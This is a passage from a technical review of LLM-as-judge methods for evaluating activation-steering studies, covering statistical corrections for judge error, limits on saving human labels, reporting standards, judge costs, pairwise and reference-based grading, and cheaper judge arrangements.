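Using separate error rates removes the false gain but can make the result very noisy. Suppose people grade 50 of the steered texts in the first example and find that 15 succeed. Even if the judge grades an unlimited number of other texts, the corrected success rate has a standard error of about 12 points. The success rate among the 50 human-graded texts has a standard error of 6.5 points, so the researcher would get a more precise estimate from the human grades alone.

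The correction does so badly because it uses the human grades only to estimate t and f. It ignores their most direct evidence, which is how many of the 50 texts succeeded. Prediction-powered inference, a newer method, starts from the human average and uses the judge to adjust it:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all texts − judge's average on the sample)

The term in brackets shows whether the sample happened to contain texts that the judge scores higher or lower than usual. The weight λ depends on how well the judge's scores predict the human ones. If they predict them poorly, λ is near 0 and the human average stays almost unchanged.

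In Fiedler's biology test, this method gave Gemma 3 a lead of 14.9 points with Mistral Large and 13.7 with Gemma 4 31B. Unlike the other methods, it correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but it made the lead about three times too large. Fiedler concludes that when a judge is this poor, researchers should make a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction with the most favourable result.

The same formula works for graded scores because it uses only averages. Suppose the judge's scores for steered texts in an AxBench-style study average 0.90. On the sample that people also graded, the judge's average is 0.92 and the human average is 0.74. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.74 + (0.90 − 0.92) = 0.72. The researcher should calculate AxBench's overall score for each text before averaging, since correcting the concept, instruction and fluency averages separately and then combining them would give a different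 number. Unsteered texts need a separate human-graded sample and a separate estimate.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, get more from a small sample by limiting how bad the judge can be. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood estimation, is for yes-or-no labels:

1. People label a small sample, and the judge labels both that sample and a much larger set.
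2. The sample gives a range of plausible values for t and another for f. The researchers use 75% credible intervals, which are wide for small samples and narrow for large ones.
3. A program searches for the values of p, t and f that make all the human and judge labels most probable, keeping t and f within their ranges.

In the example with 50 graded steered texts, the judge accepts 14 of the 35 failures, so f must lie between about 0.31 and 0.50. Without these limits, the program might return an implausible error rate just because it fits a chance pattern in the labels.

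The limits make the estimate less noisy but can also bias it. If the true error rate lies outside a fixed range, collecting more texts won't remove this bias. Shen and colleagues also show that when successes are rare, an error in f affects the estimate more than an equal error in t, by a factor of (1 − p)/p. At a success rate of 20%, the factor is four. Many steering settings succeed less often than that, so researchers should make sure people grade enough failures.

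In tests on toxic comments and unsafe model replies, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with existing methods, which lowers the typical error by only about 5%. A version that estimates the rates separately at different levels of judge confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30%, or the typical error by about 16%. Steering researchers could divide the texts by steering strength instead, but they would then need enough human labels at each strength.

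### How many human labels can a judge save?

Shen and colleagues' analysis also leads to a limit on how much any judge can help. Suppose people label n texts and the judge labels an unlimited number. If the judge's error rates have to be learned from those n texts, the leading methods all have about the same variance in large samples:

variance = (p(1 − p) / n) × (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the human and judge labels, and p(1 − p)/n is the variance when only the human labels are used. The judge can therefore reduce the number of human labels needed for a given precision by at most a fraction ρ².

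In the earlier example, the judge could save 60% of the human labels for unsteered text (ρ² = 0.60) but only 21% for steered text (ρ² = 0.21). With 50 human labels on steered text, using the judge would reduce the standard error from 6.5 points to 5.8. Dividing the human grading equally between the two conditions would leave the steered result less certain than the unsteered one.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most about half, whatever correction the researcher uses.

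For example, suppose every question has two possible answers, and the judge marks the model wrong whenever the judge would have chosen the other answer. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the judge is no more accurate than the model overall, it is right in at most half of these disagreements, so at least half of the answers it marks wrong are correct.

Suppose the model and the judge each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly and never miss the same one. They disagree on 20 questions, so the judge reports 20 mistakes, of which 10 are real. This gives a ρ² of 0.44. If the judge is no more accurate than the model but still does better than chance at spotting its mistakes, the highest possible ρ² in this setting is:

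(1 − 2r) / (2(1 − r))

Here r is the model's error rate, which has to be below one half. The limit approaches 0.5 as the model approaches perfect accuracy.

The figure of one half doesn't apply directly to steering, because a judge of steered text usually grades how a reply reads instead of answering the same question as the model. A small model may recognize a repetitive loop even if the steered model is better at mathematics. For a clear feature such as emojis, ρ² could be close to 1 whatever the two models' general abilities. The limit would apply more directly to a test of whether steering made a model's factual answers more accurate.

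The limit based on ρ² also applies to graded scores when the researcher uses prediction-powered inference with the best value of λ, where ρ is the ordinary correlation between human and judge scores. GPT-4o-mini's correlation with people on AxBench texts was 0.58, so ρ² is about 0.34 and the judge could reduce the number of human grades needed by at most about a third. Halving the number would take a correlation of about 0.71. The researcher has to measure the correlation among texts within one condition, where it is often lower than across a range of steering strengths.

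This limit would not apply if researchers already knew the judge's exact error rates. They could then reduce the variance as far as they liked by collecting more judge labels, without any new human ones. Researchers may be tempted to reuse error rates measured on other texts for this reason, but in Fiedler's biology test doing so enlarged a gap that was already in the wrong direction.

### What researchers should report

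*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting standard for studies that use a language model as a judge. It consists of 45 questions on five cards, which cover the context, the grading criteria, trials of the judge, the final setup and the evaluation of the results. Researchers record details such as the judge's version, the date they used it, what it cost and whether they tested its validity and reliability. They also report whether their test set included difficult cases. For steering, these should include over-steered text.

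The cards leave out two things that matter for steering. One is whether the judge helped produce the texts it grades, for example by writing the training examples or choosing the steering strength. The other is separate error rates for steered and unsteered text.

Fiedler's checklist comes closer to the second point. Fiedler asks researchers who compare models to report t, f and J with confidence intervals, the difference in J, and whether the correction used shared or separate error rates. Fiedler also asks them to keep matching items together when they calculate uncertainty. In a steering study, this means keeping the steered and unsteered replies to the same prompt together, because a difficult prompt can affect both.

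For this section's example, a useful report would include the judge's acceptance rates: 90% of successes in both conditions, 10% of failures in unsteered text, and 40% of failures in steered text. It would also give the number of human-graded texts used to calculate each rate. Readers could then see that the judge's 21-point gain might not be real.

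## What does a stronger judge cost, and when will a cheaper arrangement do?

In the example below, a leading model costs about 34 times as much per call as a cheap one, and more than 200 times as much if it reasons before each score. The total is still modest for one steering method, but the price can limit what researchers can test when they benchmark many methods or score every reply on dozens of behaviours. Cheaper arrangements each fix a different fault and can provide some of a stronger judge's benefits.

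### The bill for one sweep

For one steering method at one layer of AxBench, scoring everything takes one call for each combination of concept, instruction, strength and rubric:

500 × 10 × 14 × 3 = 210,000 calls

Suppose each call uses 600 input tokens and 50 output tokens, and a leading model costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. (These are example prices, and real ones change often.) For 210,000 calls, the input costs $504 and the output $210, or $714 in total. If the model also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each score, and the provider charges for them as output, the bill rises by $4,200.

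Some models cost far less. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, report paying about $0.10 per 1,000 calls for DeepSeek-Chat. Their prompts differ from AxBench's, so the comparison is approximate. The last column covers all of AxBench's sweeps, which include eight methods with an adjustable strength, each at two layers of two models.

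| Judge | 1,000 calls | One sweep | 32 sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat, at the reported rate | $0.10 | $21 | $672 |
| Leading model, short answers | $3.40 | $714 | $22,848 |
| Leading model, with reasoning | $23.40 | $4,914 | $157,248 |

Writing the training examples costs almost nothing by comparison. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 36,000 examples for 500 concepts at less than $0.00006 each, or about $2 at most in total.

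Time matters too. If each call takes two seconds, 210,000 calls made one after another take nearly five days, while 50 at a time take under two and a half hours. Providers also limit how many calls a customer can make per minute. At a limit of 1,000, the sweep would take at least three and a half hours, however many calls ran at once.

Researchers who run an open judge themselves need computing time. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* used Gemma-4-31B to score about 128,000 replies from each steered model on 67 behaviours, or 8.6 million scores per model. The paper reports that scoring took about 18 hours on a single data-centre GPU for each of six sets of prompts, or 108 hours per model. Generating the replies took 12 to 17 hours per set. At the leading model's example price for short answers, 8.6 million calls would cost about $29,000.

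### Calls that a researcher can skip

Some savings don't require a different judge. In AxBench, only the chosen steering strength needs scores on the test half of the instructions. Skipping those scores for the other strengths reduces the sweep from 210,000 judge calls to 112,500, and the cost for short answers from $714 to about $383, without changing the result.

The judge can also stop grading a reply at the first 0, because one 0 makes the overall score 0. A reply with no zeros scores at least 1. Since vectors made by subtracting averages scored 0.239 overall, at most 24% of their test replies had no zeros. If the first rubric caught every zero, the judge would need about 1.5 calls per reply instead of three. The real saving would be smaller, because different replies fail on different rubrics. The researcher would also no longer have a full set of scores for each rubric.

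Simple code can remove some broken text before the judge reads it. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* accepted a range of steering strengths only if every sampled reply passed two tests. The first allowed perplexity, a measure of how poorly the unsteered model predicts the text, to rise by at most 20%. The second required a minimum share of unique content. The second test can catch repetitive loops that the first misses, because repetition can be easy to predict and so have low perplexity.

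Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used a similar check on steered conversations. They measured how many four-word sequences in each turn had appeared in earlier turns, and compared the result with unsteered conversations because some repetition is normal. Such filters can catch broken replies, but they don't measure whether a fluent reply shows the concept.

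### Comparing two replies

A judge can also compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the one that shows more of the target quality. This can reveal differences too small to change a coarse score, since two replies may both deserve 1 out of 2 for a concept even though one shows it more clearly.

Pan and colleagues chose this method after finding that steering barely affected absolute scores. They steered Llama models towards one of four values, such as accuracy or social justice, in answers to questions about climate. When DeepSeek-Chat scored replies from 0 to 10, steering strength explained less than 3% of the variation (R² < 0.03). When it compared steered replies with unsteered ones, the win rates were 55% to 65%, where 50% means no effect.

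These figures conflict less than they appear to. Suppose steered and unsteered replies have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and a steered reply beats an unsteered one 60% of the time. The two averages then differ by about 0.36 standard deviations, and steering accounts for only about 3% of the variation in scores. But with 200 replies of each kind, the difference is about 3.6 standard errors, so a researcher could detect it by comparing average absolute scores.

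Pairwise comparison helps partly because it matches replies to the same question, which cancels differences between questions. Absolute scores can be matched the same way after grading. Wu and colleagues, for example, used the scores they already had to compare methods concept by concept, with no further judge calls. Subtraction vectors beat sparse-autoencoder features on about 59% of concepts, counting ties as half a win.

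For larger effects, scoring replies and comparing them may well give the same result. Herbster and colleagues used system prompts to make Llama-3.3-70B dishonest or dismissive, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. GPT-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, scored the replies from 0 to 100. It then compared replies in tournaments between five steering strengths and two unsteered baselines, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. The tournaments ranked the strengths in the same order as the scores. But both tests used the same judge, so any misreading of honesty or compassion would affect both.

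Pairwise comparison can also work with a cheap judge when the result is an average over many replies. Pan and colleagues' main measure is the steered reply's win rate on the target value minus its average win rate on the other three values. For their best method, this was 15.42 percentage points with DeepSeek-Chat as judge and 15.25 with GPT-4o. The two judges agreed only moderately on individual comparisons (kappa 0.39). GPT-4o is an older model, so the test doesn't show what a current leading model would find. The paper's 350,910 votes would cost about $35 at DeepSeek-Chat's rate.

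The number of comparisons can grow quickly. Comparing all 14 strengths with one another means judging 91 pairs per instruction, or 182 calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Comparing each strength only with the unsteered reply takes 28 calls in both orders, and scoring the replies separately takes 14.

A win rate doesn't show how many replies succeed, since a reply can beat a poor alternative and still fail. It also doesn't necessarily penalize broken text. Pan and colleagues asked which reply placed more emphasis on a value, and a reply crammed with words about justice could win even if the text was broken, so fluency needs a separate check. They warn that style can mislead judges more easily in pairwise comparisons than in absolute scoring.

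### Giving the judge a reference reply

A researcher can keep absolute scores and still give the judge a reference for comparison. In *But what is your honest answer?*, Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) used steering to write the reference. A small Gemma model commented twice on each of 300 short poems, once after being asked to be objective and once after the user said they really liked the poem. GPT-4.1 nano scored the comments for sycophancy from 1 to 10.

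The researchers' method, JUSSA, also gave the judge a comment that the Gemma model wrote for the same prompt while steered towards honesty. The table shows how often the judge scored the comment written after praise as more sycophantic than the objective one.

| What the judge saw | Higher | Equal | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comment at a time | 42.3% | 57.0% | 1.0% |
| One comment and an honest alternative | 76.7% | 20.7% | 2.7% |
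| Both comments together | 88.7% | 0% | 11.3% |

The honest alternative helped mainly by reducing ties. When the judge scored the comments separately and gave them different scores, it was right about 98% of the time if praise always made the comment more sycophantic, and 97% of the time with the alternative. When it saw both comments together, it never gave a tie but was right only 89% of the time.

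Eshuijs and colleagues also tested JUSSA on 13 categories of manipulation, using GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku as judges. The steered alternative improved detection across the categories, even though they had trained the steering vector on one example from one of them. It also raised scores for the more honest replies, so researchers can't compare JUSSA scores directly with ordinary ones.

Using JUSSA to grade steered replies would require a different reference. If a researcher generated the reference with the vector under test, it could have the same faults as the reply being graded. An unsteered reference would avoid this, but Eshuijs and colleagues didn't use JUSSA to grade steered replies. The reference also makes the judge's input longer and may require generating another reply.

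### Reading a score from probabilities

Before a judge writes a rating, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If researchers have access to these probabilities, they can calculate the average rating from a single pass:

score = sum of (rating × probability of that rating)

The probabilities are first rescaled to add up to 1 across the allowed ratings. Suppose a judge gives one reply a 55% chance of scoring 1 and a 45% chance of scoring 2, and gives another reply chances of 95% and 5%. If the judge writes only the most likely rating, both replies score 1. If the ratings are averaged, weighted by probability, the replies score 1.45 and 1.05.

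Repeated sampling would eventually show the same difference, but it would take about 99 calls to estimate the first score with a standard error of 0.05. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* used the probabilities instead, which helps explain how a single open judge could produce millions of scores. The typical significant side effect in that study was only 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale.

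Like repeated grading, this method improves only reliability. It also leaves no room for written reasoning, and some companies don't provide the probabilities.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a forum post, gives some evidence of how much worse judges do when they skip the reasoning. Its judges rated critiques of arguments on subjects such as philosophy and AI safety. The table shows a weighted measure of how often their rankings disagreed with experts' ratings, so lower is better.

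| Judge | Score without reasoning | Score after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.108 | 0.100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.065 | 0.050 |

Skipping the reasoning increased Qwen's error by about 9% and Opus's by about 30%, but Opus's error without reasoning was still about a third lower than Qwen's with reasoning. At the example prices, a call without reasoning costs about a seventh as much, so a stronger judge that answers directly may be better value than the same judge with reasoning. The comparison isn't exact, because Opus's probabilities aren't available. The researchers averaged eight short answers from Opus instead, which would cancel the saving if every reply needed eight calls.

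### Training or choosing a better small judge

The same post describes training Qwen3.6-27B on the experts' ratings. Across five splits of the data into training and test sets, this closed about half of the gap between Qwen and Opus 4.8. On one split, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 with the standard training, and to 0.053 with training four times as long. The longer run used 262 critiques, so a few hundred human ratings were enough for a large improvement.

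Much of the gain came from rejecting weak critiques. On one test set, scored from 0 to 1, the untrained model gave 0.9 or higher to 29% of the worst model-written critiques and 10% of the worst human-written ones. The trained model scored none that high. It still outperformed the untrained model when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it hadn't simply memorized the wording.

That is encouraging for steering, but critiques of arguments are very different from over-steered replies. A steering study would therefore need its own training examples, including broken replies, and would need to set aside some human grades for testing. Training on human grades instead of a larger model's scores avoids copying that model's mistakes.

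Researchers can also look for a better prompt before training or buying another judge. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) searched 4,480 judge configurations for those that agreed best with human preferences at a given cost. The configurations combined seven open models, 80 prompts, four temperatures and two ways of handling the order of answers.

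The researchers tested every combination on a ninth of the examples, then the best third on a third of the examples, and finally the best ninth on all of them. Each stage costs the same, so the whole search costs a third as much as testing every combination in full. They saved more by using people's choices between pairs of answers instead of having every candidate judge rank many models. They estimate their search cost about $2,000, compared with about $2 million for the usual approach. They report finding open-model judges that were more accurate and cheaper than existing ones.

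Larger judges still agreed with people more often. With one default prompt and ties allowed as a third verdict, Qwen2.5 judges matched human verdicts 36% of the time at 0.5 billion parameters, 45% at 7 billion and 50% at 72 billion. Those below 7 billion did no better than always choosing the longer answer. Small judges look weaker here than on SLMJury's questions with reference answers, and most steering rubrics are closer to this task of choosing between open-ended replies.

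### Panels and escalation

Researchers can also combine several small judges, as Verga and colleagues proposed in 2024. Suppose three judges each misgrade 20% of texts. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on only about 10%. If half of each judge's errors are on texts that all three misgrade, such as fluent replies full of keywords, the majority is wrong on about 13%. If all the errors are shared, the panel is no better than one judge. At DeepSeek-Chat's rate, three judges would cost $63 for a full AxBench sweep. At that price, a panel is worth considering if its members come from different model families and make different mistakes.

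Another option is to send only uncertain cases to a stronger judge, as in *Trust or Escalate* (2024). A small judge may be uncertain when it spreads its probabilities across several ratings or gives different answers on repeated calls. For example, Pan and colleagues' three calls disagreed on 38% of comparisons.

Suppose a small judge gives high-confidence grades to 80% of texts, and 5% of those grades are wrong, compared with 35% of its grades for the rest. Its overall error rate is 11%. If a stronger judge regrades the low-confidence texts and gets 10% of them wrong, the overall rate falls to 6%. For one sweep with short answers, this costs about $164 ($21 for the small judge and $143 for the stronger one), compared with $714 for having the stronger judge grade every text.

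A rule that escalates only uncertain cases can't correct the small judge's confident mistakes. When the untrained Qwen gave very weak critiques 0.9 or higher, its probabilities were concentrated on the top ratings, so the rule would probably have accepted those scores. The stronger judge therefore also needs to check some of the texts that the small judge scores confidently.

### A small judge for the sweep, a stronger one for the finalists

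The same ideas can reduce the cost of a full sweep. For example, a small judge scores all 14 strengths on five instructions, and a stronger judge rescores the best three for each concept, plus one of the 11 rejected strengths chosen at random. The stronger judge then picks the winner from the three finalists, and a separate final judge, assumed here to cost the same, scores the winner on five new instructions.

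| Step | Calls | Short answers | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small judge scores all strengths | 105,000 | $10.50 | $10.50 |
| Stronger judge rescores three finalists | 22,500 | $76.50 | $526.50 |
| Stronger judge rescores one rejected strength | 7,500 | $25.50 | $175.50 |
| Final judge scores the winner | 7,500 | $25.50 | $175.50 |
| Total | 142,500 | $138.00 | $888.00 |

Using leading models throughout would take 112,500 calls and cost about $383 with short answers or $2,633 with reasoning. For one sweep with short answers, the mixed design saves about $245, which may not justify the work of running and checking an extra judge. Across 32 sweeps with reasoning, it saves about $56,000.

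The rejected strengths are in the design because rescoring only the finalists can't reveal good settings that the small judge threw out. Suppose the small judge marks down childish grammar, as in the earlier example of a small child's voice. These invented scores show five of the strengths:

| Strength | Small judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
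| 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

If these were the only strengths, the three finalists would be 0.8, 1.2 and 2.0. The stronger judge would choose 0.8 and never score 1.6, the best setting. Its scores for the finalists would suggest that the small judge is too lenient, although the small judge's more serious mistake was scoring successful replies too low.

The random checks show how often the small judge rejects a strength that beats the best finalist. Suppose the researcher checks one of the 11 rejected strengths for each of the 500 concepts, and it beats the best finalist for 15 concepts, or 3%. The expected number of better strengths among the rejects is then 11 × 0.03, or 0.33 per concept, so up to a third of concepts could have a better setting that the small judge rejected.

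Some of those 15 apparent improvements may be luck, so the researcher should test them on new instructions. If the improvements remain and occur mostly for one kind of concept, such as unusual voices, the stronger judge should score all 14 strengths for those concepts. If they remain and occur across all kinds of concepts, the small judge isn't good enough to choose the finalists.
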